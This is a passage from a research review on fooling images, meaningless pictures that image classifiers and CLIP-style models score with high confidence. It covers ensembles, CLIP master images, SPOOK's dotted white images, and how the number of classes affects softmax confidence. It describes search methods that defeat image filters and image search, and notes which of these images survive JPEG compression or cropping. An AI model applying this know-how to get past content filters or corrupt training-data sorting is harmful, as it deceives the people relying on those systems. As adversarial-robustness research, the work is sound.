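Of the changes Fort and colleagues tried, only ensembling both improved accuracy and made the regions smaller. They trained several ResNets independently and averaged their confidences. The slice dimension needed to reach the regions increased with the number of networks, roughly in proportion for small ensembles.

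Their explanation is that each network's region lacks its own random set of directions, and the ensemble's region lacks every direction missing from any of its members. In three-dimensional space, for example, two random planes each lack one direction, and they intersect in a line, which lacks two. If a single network's region lacked 50 of the 3,072 dimensions, the region of an ensemble of three would lack about 150. It would be smaller but still very large, with about 2,920 dimensions.

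Borji took heavily altered images that one network still labelled correctly and showed them to a second network. The second network gave the same label about 97% of the time on MNIST, 50% or 23% on CIFAR-10 depending on which network the images came from, and about 10% on ImageNet. This provides some support for the idea that different networks are confident about different images, so averaging should help more with photographs than with digits.

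In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues tested patterns on an ensemble of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. For 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, patterns fooled the ensemble with an average confidence of 90% or more. The highest average was 100%. An average of 90% across three networks requires at least 70% from each, so these patterns fooled all three.

The ensemble was harder to fool, since its median confidence was more than 20 points below that of AlexNet alone after a slightly longer search. But two of its three networks had nearly the same design, which probably weakened the protection, and the search was short compared with the extended runs of Gupta and colleagues.

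### Does a large region contain unrecognisable images?

Fort and colleagues estimated the dimension of each CIFAR-10 class's photographs in three ways, to compare the photographs with the regions. The effective dimension, which they also measured for the regions, was about 4.5. Capturing 90% of the variation among a class's photographs took about 98 directions. The participation ratio, which measures how evenly the variation is spread over directions, was about 260.

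The last figure looks too high. If 98 directions hold 90% of the variation, the participation ratio, as usually defined, cannot exceed 98/0.81, or about 121. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) later put the same measure at about 10. On any of these estimates, the photographs occupy a tiny part of a 3,000-dimensional region.

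People still recognise a photograph of a cat after a little noise is added, whichever of its 3,072 values the noise changes. The images that people would call cats therefore also extend in every direction, much further than the photographs alone, so the rest of the region isn't necessarily unrecognisable.

The starting points raise a similar problem, because a search that begins with a photograph of a truck and ends at 50% confidence in "cat" may produce a picture that still looks like a truck. That would be an adversarial example, not a fooling image. Fort and colleagues write that starting from other distributions made no difference to the measured dimension, but they did not test whether people could recognise the resulting images. The 50% threshold is also far below the 99.99% confidence reported for the best-known fooling images.

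Salvatore and colleagues avoided both problems. They started from random noise, kept every pixel value within the range of a real image, and followed the gradient until the confidence in the target class passed 90%. They collected up to a million such images per class and computed their participation ratio. For a network with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 dimensions, and almost all the images looked like noise. On ImageNet, with a confidence threshold of 80%, a ResNet-50 had regions of more than 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions.

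Part of this result comes from the method. Random noise varies almost equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is already nearly 3,072. The search stops at the first image that passes the threshold, so a ratio of 3,060 mostly means that the search hardly had to move from its starting image. Indeed, for the networks with the largest regions, the squared distance from a noise image to a 90% image was close to zero, while two random noise images are on average a squared distance of 512 apart. This distance is more informative about fooling than the dimension is, because it means that almost any noise image is very close to one that the network classifies with high confidence as, for example, a cat.

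Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks but did not vary the size of the training set. Most of the networks were trained to resist adversarial examples, mainly through worst-case training, and those that resisted more of them had smaller regions. The most resistant networks had a participation ratio of about 250, and for a few of their classes the search from noise produced a recognisable horse or deer.

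This seems to contradict Fort and colleagues, who found that networks with larger regions coped better with random noise and 15 other kinds of image corruption, but the two studies tested different kinds of robustness in different networks. Fort and colleagues compared networks with ordinary training, where the regions grow along with accuracy. Worst-case training instead penalises confidence in the wrong class near each training image. Some of the most resistant networks had also trained on extra images from generative models, so more data doesn't always go with larger regions. How a network uses the data also matters, but these 18 networks differed in too many ways to separate that from the effect of the amount of data.

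### Confidence on images nobody searched for

Other researchers have varied the number of training images and then shown the networks unfamiliar images, without searching for images that score highly. In most of their results, networks trained on more data did better.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) trained ResNets on varying numbers of CIFAR-10 photographs. With few training photographs, softmax confidence became much worse at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, while a method that measured distances between the networks' internal features still worked well. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) used 20 training-set sizes from 100 to 60,000. As the training set grew, the network's uncertainty became better at separating familiar test images from ImageNet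 photographs and from copies of the test images with heavy salt-and-pepper noise. These noisy copies are the closest any of these experiments comes to testing static, but they are still made from real images.

*On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) found that networks trained on fewer photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, were also more overconfident on ordinary test images, because their accuracy fell quickly as the training set shrank.

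The pattern is less regular in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024), which trained groups of ten networks, varying both the number of images and the size of the networks, and measured how much the ten disagreed about each test image. Disagreement should be greatest on unfamiliar images, which would make it a useful warning sign. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers. Large networks trained on many images did disagree more about the house numbers than about familiar images, but large networks trained on few images and small networks trained on many disagreed less. Adding training images for a small network could therefore make disagreement a worse warning sign.

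*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 networks that share the ResNet-50 design but were trained differently, including with several kinds of data augmentation. Their accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict how well 21 methods could detect unfamiliar images, which is a further reason not to treat better training as a cure for fooling examples.

These findings are compatible with those of Fort and colleagues, who did not choose their unfamiliar images for the scores they received. More training images may lower a classifier's confidence on a typical unfamiliar image and still enlarge the region where a search can find fooling examples.

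No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would train one network design on 250 to 50,000 images, run the same search from noise or a black image on each network, and count the queries needed to reach, say, 99% confidence. With a method as fast as SPOOF, the search itself would take little compute. The number of queries should rise with the size of the training set if Nguyen and colleagues were right in 2014, and fall if region size decides how easy a network is to fool.

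## Networks trained on hundreds of millions of images or more

The experiments on training-set size used at most 50,000 photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, about 300 times as many as ImageNet contains. Networks pretrained on very large collections are much better than older ones at flagging photographs of unfamiliar things. But simple searches still find meaningless images that fool them, some by changing less than 1% of a blank picture.

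### Flagging unfamiliar photographs

The evidence in favour of scale comes from tests with ordinary photographs. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) started with vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and trained them further on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They then tested the networks on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 photographs. The two sets look alike but have different classes, so a good detector should flag the CIFAR-10 pictures as unfamiliar.

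A network represents each picture internally as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The researchers scored a picture as more unfamiliar the further its embedding lay from the nearest class of training pictures, relative to the normal spread of the training embeddings. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The best earlier result on this test was about 85%. The pretrained transformers reached 96%, as did the researchers when they sorted 3,780 of the pictures by eye.

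The design and size of the network mattered as well as its pretraining. A ResNet-50 with the same pretraining reached only 82%, and a much larger ResNet reached 90%.

Newer networks can detect unfamiliar images well without any further training. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested three sizes of DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that learned from photographs without labels or captions. They measured how far each test picture's embedding lay from the embeddings of 200 ImageNet classes taken together. On two difficult sets of unfamiliar photographs, the average AUROC was 70.7% for the small network, 79.7% for the base size and 88.7% for the large one. The trend did not hold on the easy task of telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, where the AUROC fell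 from 99.7% to 98.3%, but there was hardly any room to improve. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that CLIP and DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, beat networks pretrained only on ImageNet by a large margin.

Li and colleagues compared 54 pretrained networks and found that detection of unfamiliar classes improves with scale, but very slowly when those classes resemble the familiar ones. To test how well the embeddings separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both, which no real detector would have. Even on the largest DINOv2 network, pretrained on 142 million images, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC. They conclude that no detector using those embeddings could reach a perfect score. That is a little too strong, because a more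 flexible classifier might do better.

### Typical images and searched images

An AUROC is an average over photographs collected before the test, whereas a search for fooling images is meant to find exceptions. A detector could rank 99% of unfamiliar pictures correctly and still score some picture that nobody has collected as very familiar.

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested a large pretrained vision transformer that distinguished unfamiliar CIFAR-10 pictures from familiar CIFAR-100 ones with an AUROC of 97.98%. Fort altered 128 CIFAR-10 pictures to make them score as familiar, changing each pixel value by at most one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The AUROC fell to 41.33%, which is worse than guessing, because the altered pictures now usually scored as more familiar than the genuine CIFAR-100 ones. The AUROC of a detector based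 on CLIP fell from 94.68% to below 10%.

Much of the damage came from how many pixel values the search could change. CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide, and the transformer enlarges them to 384, which gives the search 144 times as many values to adjust. When Fort altered the small pictures before enlarging them, the AUROC stayed at 93.11%.

Fort's altered pictures are still recognisable photographs, so they are closer to adversarial examples than to fooling images. But they show that a network can be excellent at flagging unfamiliar photographs and still be very poor at resisting a search for alterations that fool it. A separate test is needed to find out whether scale protects against meaningless images.

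### One image for 25 captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text, whose embeddings have the same length. Training moved the embedding of each picture closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. For an image x with embedding g(x) and a text c with embedding f(c), the score is the cosine similarity

s(x, c) = g(x) · f(c) / (|g(x)| |f(c)|)

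which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To classify a picture, a user writes one caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and takes the caption with the highest score. An image search does the reverse, ranking many pictures by their score against one text.

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) first tested how well CLIP matched ten famous paintings to their titles. Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title and at most 0.20 with the others. The researchers then searched for one image that would match all ten titles. They started from random pixels and, in each round, adjusted them to raise the score of the lowest-scoring title. After 1,000 rounds the image, which looks like noise, scored about 0.54 with every title, higher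 than any of the paintings scored with its own.

Freiberger and colleagues repeated the search for 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and compared the result with the 1,250 real photographs of those classes in ImageNet's validation set. The image found using gradients outscored 99.92% of the photographs, all but one. An image found without access to CLIP's weights outscored 97.92%. The gradient-made image also outscored, on average, 87.3% of the photographs in the other 975 classes, which the search had not targeted. They attribute this to similarity between classes, and found, for example, that an image made for half of the words for dogs scored almost as well on the other half.

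This is a different failure from the one in the 2014 experiments. Freiberger's image scores higher than other images for a given caption, which matters for an image search. A classifier compares captions for a given image, and an image that scores equally well with 25 captions can't get more than 4% softmax confidence for any of them. So the result shows that meaningless images can score higher than any ordinary photograph, but not that a classifier would assign them to one class with high confidence.

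Freiberger and colleagues also fooled BLIP and SigLIP, two later networks that, like CLIP, match pictures with text. For these they started from a real picture and changed each pixel value by at most 15 out of 255, so the results still resemble the original. They tested unrecognisable images only on CLIP, so their results show the weakness in the newer networks only for altered pictures.

### The gap between image and text embeddings

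CLIP scores even a perfectly matched picture and caption at only about 0.3, because it embeds pictures and texts in separate regions. Freiberger and colleagues suspected that this gap makes the master images possible, since an unnatural image might get closer to a caption than any photograph can.

A made-up example with three numbers per embedding shows how a meaningless image can outscore a real photograph. The first number measures how cat-like the content is, the second measures how dog-like it is, and the third is positive for pictures and negative for texts. The caption "cat" has the embedding (0.8, 0, −0.6) and a cat photograph has (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A meaningless image with the embedding (0, 0, −1) has no cat or dog content, but it lies on the text side of the gap and scores 0.6 with both the "cat" and "dog" captions.

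Freiberger and colleagues narrowed the gap with a correction that other researchers had devised to study it. They averaged the embeddings of ImageNet's pictures and, separately, those of its labels. They then shifted every picture embedding towards the texts by a quarter of the difference between the two averages, and every text embedding towards the pictures by the same amount. In the example, this shifts the third number by 0.3 in each direction.

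| Image | Score with "cat" | Score with "dog" | "Cat", gap narrowed | "Dog", gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 0.28 | −0.36 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| Dog photograph | −0.36 | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0.75 |
| Meaningless image | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The meaningless image now scores lower than both photographs. The effect was just as large on the real CLIP, where the image that had outscored 99.92% of the photographs now outscored 3.2%. CLIP kept most of its accuracy.

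A new search on the corrected network did much better, producing an image that outscored 63.2% of the photographs. The same happens in the example, where an embedding halfway between the two shifted captions would score 0.75 with both, level with the photographs. Narrowing the gap therefore removed part of the weakness, but much less than the first figure suggested. On the corrected network, the search limited to small changes reached 44.64%, and the search run without the weights reached 38.64%.

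Freiberger and colleagues also tried to repair CLIP, retraining it on ImageNet with added noise and new fooling images, all labelled with an "off-manifold" token that belongs to no real class. The retrained network gave low scores to the old fooling images, but a new search found others that scored as well as real photographs.

*FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improved the search by rewarding a high average score over the captions and penalising uneven scores. On the ten paintings, its images scored higher than Freiberger's. Converting these images to greyscale lowers their scores sharply, while real photographs lose much less, and a detector built on that difference was 91% accurate. Chen and colleagues argue that a search would struggle to keep the score high and also pass this check. But a search that uses only grey pixels would pass automatically, so the check's usefulness depends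 on how high a grey image can score.

### Coloured dots on a white canvas

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, ran a search in which each image had one target, as in the original fooling experiments. They used the SPOOF procedure, which changes one random colour value at a time and keeps changes that raise the score, but scored images by cosine similarity to a target embedding instead of by the classifier's confidence. The search started from a white image and had 50,000 queries per target.

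SPOOK tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3. For OpenCLIP, the targets were captions, either one for each ImageNet class or descriptions of photographs from the Flickr30k collection. DINOv3 has no text network, so its targets were the average embeddings of the 50 validation photographs in each ImageNet class. An attempt succeeded if the finished image was closer to its own target than to any of the 999 others. For the ImageNet targets, this is the same as a classifier giving the image the chosen label. However, SPOOK reports ranks and similarities, and ranking first doesn't show how confident a softmax would be.

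| Network | Targets | Target ranked first | Target in top five | Colour values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, base | ImageNet captions | 94.1% | 98.5% | 0.29% |
| OpenCLIP, base | Flickr30k captions | 87.6% | 95.8% | 0.28% |
| DINOv3, small | ImageNet classes | 96.5% | 99.6% | 0.62% |
| DINOv3, base | ImageNet classes | 85.8% | 94.9% | 0.61% |
| DINOv3, large | ImageNet classes | 72.5% | 88.3% | 0.49% |

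The finished images are white squares with a few hundred coloured dots. On OpenCLIP they had an average similarity of 0.33 to their ImageNet captions, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the class, so requiring a minimum similarity would not filter them out.

In one control, Gupta and colleagues tested images with the same number of dots but random positions and colours. The target ranked first 0.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 targets, so the success depends on the search and not on dots being easy to misread. It also depends on the starting image. The success rate on the ImageNet captions dropped from 94.1% to 35.3% when the search started from a black image, and to 0.1% when it started from random noise.

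The failed search from noise doesn't show that noise-like images are safe. It accepted only about 50 changes, probably because one new colour value barely affects the embedding of an image already full of random ones. Freiberger and colleagues also started from random pixels, on a different CLIP network, and succeeded using the gradient to adjust all the pixels together.

SPOOK also shows that the gap between images and texts can't be the whole explanation, because the search still succeeded for most classes on DINOv3, which has only image embeddings. The gap does seem to contribute on CLIP. Replacing the ImageNet captions with image embeddings as targets for OpenCLIP lowered the success rate from 94.1% to 27.8%.

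### Larger networks were harder to fool

On DINOv3, the success rate fell from 96.5% to 85.8% to 72.5% as the network grew from small to base to large. This is the clearest sign so far that scale might help against a deliberate search. Barkley and colleagues' detection results on the same three sizes trend in the same direction.

A search of fixed length can't show whether the larger network has fewer fooling images or only needs a longer search. AlexNet's apparent resistance to static in 2014 disappeared when the search ran longer. SPOOK's search accepted fewer changes on the large network, 0.49% of the values against 0.61% on the base one, which suggests that improvements were harder to find.

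Other figures from the same experiment make the trend look weaker. The median similarity to the target was higher on the large network (0.69) than on the base network (0.64), and the target ranked first in more than half of the attempts on every size. But the number of bad failures grew with network size. The average rank of the target went from 2.0 to 8.5 to 23.6, so a minority of classes became much harder while the typical class remained easy. The experiment also used one trained network of each size, although the researchers repeated the search with five random seeds.

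More queries would settle part of this. If the large network reached 96.5% after, say, 200,000 queries, its advantage would only be that fooling it takes more computation. The extra computation would be modest, since a run for all 1,000 targets on the base network takes about three hours on one graphics processor. If the curve flattened well below 96.5%, the next step should be a gradient search using the network's weights, because a method that changes one value at a time can get stuck where a gradient search would not.

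The trend also concerns the size of the network, not the number of training images. Gupta and colleagues don't give the training-set sizes of any of their networks, so we can't use SPOOK to plot success against the number of training images. CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, is the clearest case of a huge training set that didn't prevent fooling. But none of these studies trained the same network on, say, 4 million and 400 million images and compared the two, so we don't know whether the smaller set would have made it easier or harder to fool.

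### How far the attack reaches

SPOOK images rarely fool any network other than the one they were made for. DINOv3 ranked the target first for 0.6% of the images made for OpenCLIP, and OpenCLIP did so for 0.2% of those made for DINOv3. The rate was about 1% or less even between two versions of OpenCLIP that divide the picture into squares of different sizes. The 2014 patterns transferred better, perhaps because they contain visible features that several networks use, such as stripes or rows of buttons, while scattered dots don't.

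The images are also fragile. In a test with 64 targets, ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate on the OpenCLIP captions for ImageNet from 93.8% to 14.1%, and on DINOv3 from 82.8% to zero. Cropping the outer edge to leave 90% of the width and height reduced both rates to 4.7%. A website that compresses every upload would therefore stop most of these images, even if the compression isn't meant as a defense.

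Compression wouldn't necessarily stop a search that compressed or cropped each candidate image before scoring it and kept only the changes that survived. The 2014 pattern search succeeded on AlexNet even though it had to raise an average score over ten crops. These particular images are easy to disrupt, but sturdier ones may exist.

Gupta and colleagues also blended each SPOOK image gradually into a real photograph of its target. The similarity usually dropped sharply along the way and recovered near the photograph. They infer that the two kinds of image reach the target by different routes through pixel space. That seems right for straight blends, but it doesn't show that the images lie in separate regions. On GoogLeNet, for example, researchers had to search for a path between recognisable and meaningless golf-ball images, but they found one.

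Both teams measured embeddings directly. Neither asked a multimodal chat model what its images showed, so their success rates don't establish how such a model would answer. The teams did show a risk for systems that rely on the score of one known network, such as image search, filters and tools that sort pictures for training sets.

### Fooling without label prediction

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues blamed fooling on discriminative training, which teaches a network only to predict labels. But SPOOK fooled DINOv3, which never learned to predict labels. This suggests that label prediction is not necessary for fooling.

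Gupta and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to build the 1,000 class averages, then classified each image by its nearest average. Like softmax, that rule must assign even a white square with dots to some class. A defender of the 2014 explanation could therefore argue that the test reintroduced labels. This would explain why every image gets a label, but not why the search could bring the dots so close to a chosen class average. The median similarity of the SPOOK images on the base network was 0.64, against 0.61 for real photographs of the class. Even a rule that rejected any picture less similar than a typical photograph would have accepted more than half of the SPOOK images.

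DINOv3's failure rules out label prediction as the only cause, but it doesn't show that labels are irrelevant. DINOv3 learned to give similar embeddings to different views of the same picture, and that task, like label prediction, doesn't require a network to represent p(x), how probable a picture is. The broader version of the argument, that networks fail because they don't represent p(x), could therefore still be right. Labels may even help in some respects. In the 2021 experiments of Fort and colleagues, a transformer pretrained without labels reached an AUROC of 89% on the CIFAR test, while one pretrained with labels, and stopped early so that the two were equally accurate, reached 93%.

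## Whether more classes help

Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that having more classes might make a network harder to fool. The softmax formula partly supports this idea, because a fooling image's target class has to score higher than every other class. But searches using more computation have found fooling images for networks with 1,000 classes, and in the largest experiment on class count, adding classes made unfamiliar photographs harder to reject.

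### How far ahead the target must be

Suppose the target's logit is higher than every other logit by the same lead m, and there are K classes in all. Softmax then gives the target a confidence of

exp(m) / (exp(m) + K − 1)

For 99% confidence, exp(m) must be 99 times as large as K − 1, so the lead must be ln(99(K − 1)).

| Classes | Lead needed for 99% | Confidence with a lead of 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
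| 2 | 4.6 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 6.8 | 99% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 47% |
| 21,000 | 14.5 | 4% |

If the top logit leads every other logit by the same amount, a lead that gives 99% confidence with ten classes gives only 47% with a thousand. Adding classes therefore lowers the confidence of a fooling image if its logits stay the same. But a search can increase the lead, and each tenfold increase in classes adds only about 2.3 to the lead needed for 99% confidence. If every accepted change to the image added the same amount to the lead, a search against 1,000 classes would need 1.7 times as many changes as a search against ten.

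Training also counteracts the difficulty that extra classes create for fooling images. With 1,000 classes, the correct class's score must exceed the others by more than with ten for a training photograph to reach the same confidence. Larger weights widen this gap and reduce the loss, but they also make fooling images more confident.

### One close rival

A single class with nearly the same logit as the target class lowers the target's confidence more than hundreds of classes with much lower logits. If the closest class's logit is d below the target's, the target's confidence can't exceed 1/(1 + exp(−d)), whatever the other logits are. The limit is 50% when the two logits are equal and 73% when they differ by 1. Reaching 99% takes a gap of at least 4.6.

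The table shows this calculation for the two spaniel classes in the 2014 example, using a hypothetical network where the other 998 classes all have a logit of 0.

| Logit for "Japanese spaniel" | Logit for "Blenheim spaniel" | Confidence in "Japanese spaniel" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 48.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 50.0% |
| 15 | 10 | 99.3% |

Features that Japanese and Blenheim spaniels share, such as long ears, can raise the confidence in either breed to almost 50% but no further. To go higher, the search must find a feature that raises one breed's logit more than the other's. Any network that can tell the breeds apart in photographs must respond to some such feature, because otherwise it would give them equal logits on every image. Colour might be enough, since a Japanese spaniel's patches are usually black and a Blenheim's are chestnut.

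Whether a similar class limits a classifier's confidence in a fooling image depends on the search method. With two spaniel breeds, random changes to many pixels at once may keep raising the logits of both, and the search may stall near 50% confidence. A gradient search has an advantage because it can follow the features that separate the breeds. When each breed has 50%, the gradient of the logarithm of the confidence is half the difference between the gradients of their logits, so shared features cancel out.

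A network with only these two classes would have the same 50% limit, and adding 998 unrelated classes would barely change it. If more classes make fooling harder, this is probably mainly because some of the new classes closely resemble existing ones.

### Did close rivals stop the searches?

The low confidence for dog and cat classes in the 2014 pattern search fits this explanation, but the results for lizard classes fit it less well. In one run, the patterns for three kinds of lizard looked alike, but the classifier gave each a high confidence for its own kind. No image can get more than 50% for two classes at once, so small differences between the patterns must have been enough for the classifier to tell the lizards apart.

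The rerun with larger budgets is stronger evidence. Gupta and colleagues reached a median confidence of 99.91% with static on AlexNet. At that confidence, the top class's logit is 13.9 above the others if the other 999 classes tie, and at least 7.0 above the next highest in any case. On ViT-B/16, their SPOOF search reached a median of 95% after 13,700 queries, and the dog and cat classes averaged 95% or more by the end of the run. At 95% confidence, the top logit is at least 2.9 above the next highest, so scattered dots were enough to separate one breed of dog from another.

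The presence of similar classes may also explain why a minority of AlexNet classes stayed at low confidence under SPOOF, but Gupta and colleagues don't analyse whether these classes resemble other classes more closely than the rest do.

The size of the high-confidence regions also gives little reason to think that more classes help. Fort and colleagues found these regions nearly as large as the whole space on CIFAR-100 too, but they used a confidence threshold of 50%, so the result is weak evidence of how hard it is to reach 99%.

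### From 50 classes to 1,000

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) varied the number of classes, but they tested unfamiliar photographs and did not search for fooling images. They drew between 50 and 1,000 classes at random from ImageNet and trained a classifier on 700 images of each. The unfamiliar photographs came from one collection of plants, two of natural scenes and one of textures.

Huang and Li set each classifier's confidence cut-off so that 95% of ImageNet photographs passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed. This false-positive rate rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. Salehi and colleagues credit them as the first to show that detection can get much worse as the number of classes grows.

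The classifier with 1,000 classes also had 20 times as many training images as the one with 50, so Huang and Li repeated the experiment with 35,000 images for each classifier. That gave 700 images per class with 50 classes and 35 with 1,000. The false-positive rate rose more steeply as classes were added, from 14.45% to 88.02% on one of the scene collections. On the plants it rose by 56.74 percentage points, compared with 42.34 when the number of images grew with the number of classes.

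The two versions are identical at 50 classes, where the rate for plants was about 21%. At 1,000 classes, it must therefore have been about 78% with 35,000 images and 63% with 700,000. Multiplying the classes by 20 raised the rate by about 57 points, and multiplying the images by 20 then lowered it by only about 15.

The classifiers used features from a network that had already learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and in the main experiments Huang and Li retrained only its last layer. The results therefore don't show how a network trained on only 50 classes would behave. The longer lists also contained more classes that resemble each other. A random 50 classes include on average six or seven of ImageNet's 130 cat and dog classes, while the full list has all of them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding classes from the effect of adding similar ones.

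Huang and Li's remedy was to keep all 1,000 classes but divide them into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artefacts. Each group has its own softmax and an extra option, "others", which the classifier learns from the training images of the other seven groups. The detector treats an image as unfamiliar if "others" gets high confidence in every group. At 1,000 classes this lowered the average false-positive rate from 76.96% to 39.97%, while accuracy barely changed (75.16% against 75.20%). Many of the false positives therefore came from putting all the classes into one softmax. However, a fooling image would need a low "others" value in only one of the eight groups to be accepted, and Huang and Li did not test how hard that is to achieve.

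### Real photographs lose confidence too

Adding classes can lower a network's confidence in unfamiliar images and still let more of them pass the cut-off. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that confidence falls for real photographs as well. A network with classes for many dog breeds, for example, may spread its confidence over several of them because the exact breed is hard to determine, even though it was trained on dogs. The cut-off must then be lower to let 95% of real photographs through, so more unfamiliar images pass too.

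Hein and colleagues trained one ResNet on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training photographs but differ in the number of classes. They tested both networks on noise that they had smoothed and stretched to full contrast. They also ran a gradient search that started from the noise images and could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures below are for ordinary training.

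| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average top confidence, real test photographs | 94.9% | 75.1% |
| Average top confidence, noise | 82.5% | 61.4% |
| AUROC, photographs against noise | 82.7% | 67.2% |
| Noise images that pass when 95% of photographs do | 81.8% | 92.8% |
| Average top confidence after the search | 100.0% | 100.0% |

With 100 classes instead of 10, the network's average confidence fell by about 21 points on noise and about 20 points on photographs. The gap between the averages barely changed, but the network became worse at separating noise from photographs. This is probably because it mislabelled 32% of the CIFAR-100 test photographs, compared with 9% for CIFAR-10, so its confidence on many photographs was as low as on noise.

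Other ways of scoring images don't remove the difference. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) compares five detection methods on six collections of unfamiliar photographs, and all five did worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The false-positive rate rose from 51.04% to 80.41% with softmax confidence, and from 37.21% to 57.03% with the paper's own method, which estimates how probable an image's features are.

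They also use a simple model that helps to explain why meaningless inputs can still get high confidence after classes are added. Each input is a single number, and there are two classes, centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. An input of 6 is about 3,000 times less probable under the nearer class than an input at that class's centre, but the nearer class's logit is 24 higher than the other's, which gives practically 100% confidence. Adding a third class centred at 6 makes this input typical of a class. But for an input of 10, the new class's logit is 24 higher than that of the class centred at 2, so the same problem occurs further out.

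Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the largest logit as the score instead of the largest softmax probability, which falls when similar classes share the confidence. On CIFAR-10 this made little difference, with an average AUROC of 90.22% for the logit and 90.08% for softmax. The gain was larger for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes (87.2% against 85.2%) and largest for one trained on 365 kinds of scene (85.8% against 76.0%). With softmax, the 365-class network did worse than the 1,000-class one, perhaps because many scenes resemble each other, although the two tests did not use exactly the same unfamiliar images.

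The largest logit doesn't depend on the other classes' logits, which is a drawback when someone is searching for fooling images. The search only has to raise the target's logit and doesn't need to find features that separate one spaniel from another. Leaving out the other classes makes familiar photographs easier to recognise, but it also removes the competition between classes that was supposed to make fooling harder.

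*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), a much smaller study, found no consistent effect of class count. It trained classifiers on brain-signal recordings of two or three kinds of imagined movement. In one dataset, one method was significantly better with two classes. In another, three methods were better with three classes, and there were no significant differences in the third. Going from two classes to three is a very small change compared with Huang and Li's range, so this is weak evidence about image classifiers with hundreds of classes.

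### Searching with the images held fixed

The CIFAR comparison is the closest to a test of the 2014 hypothesis, because the number of images is the same and Hein and colleagues ran a search. The search reached an average confidence of 100.0% on both networks, so ten times as many classes did not prevent fooling. Because both results are at the maximum, they don't show whether the search took longer with 100 classes. The search could also raise the confidence of whichever class was easiest, whereas Nguyen and colleagues tried to fool the network for every class. The two sets also contain different photographs, which the networks classified with very different accuracy.

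No study seems to have varied the number of classes on a fixed set of images and then searched for fooling images class by class. ImageNet would suit such a test because its classes form a tree. Researchers could train the same network on the same 1.3 million photographs with 1,000 labels, then with a few hundred broader ones, and finally with Huang and Li's eight groups. Running SPOOF on each network and counting the queries needed for 99% confidence would show how much the labels alone matter. A second comparison, between 100 breeds of dog and 100 unrelated objects, would separate the effect of similar classes from that of the number of classes. If similar classes make fooling difficult, the network trained on dogs should take far more queries to fool than the one trained on objects.

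### Classes written as text

In networks like CLIP, the user defines the classes by writing captions. CLIP multiplies each cosine similarity by a learned factor, which is 100 in the released networks, so a logit lead of 11.5 is a difference of 0.115 in similarity. A picture that scores 0.27 with its own caption and 0.20 with every other would get 99% confidence against nine other captions, but only 52% against 999. A longer list therefore lowers confidence on genuine pictures here too, and near-synonyms such as "dog" and "puppy" can divide the confidence as the two spaniel classes do.

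The coloured dots that fooled OpenCLIP usually matched their target better than any of the other 999 ImageNet captions, although the search ignored those captions. Adding captions might provide a better match, especially if one is "coloured dots on a white background". But the user would have to think of that caption in advance, and a new search could be designed to lower its score.

The hypothesis is also easiest to test on these networks, because changing the list of captions doesn't require retraining. The same search could run on one network with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 captions, raising the softmax confidence instead of the similarity. Since the weights would stay the same, any difference in the number of queries needed would come from the competition between captions.

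## Teaching a classifier to recognise images that belong to no class

An ordinary classifier's loss has no term for images that belong to none of its classes. Researchers have tried adding such images to the training set and letting a trained network answer "unknown". Most of these repairs do well on fooling images that have already been collected. But when a new search looks for images that fool the repaired classifier, the repairs fail, or work only against one kind of search or for one kind of image.

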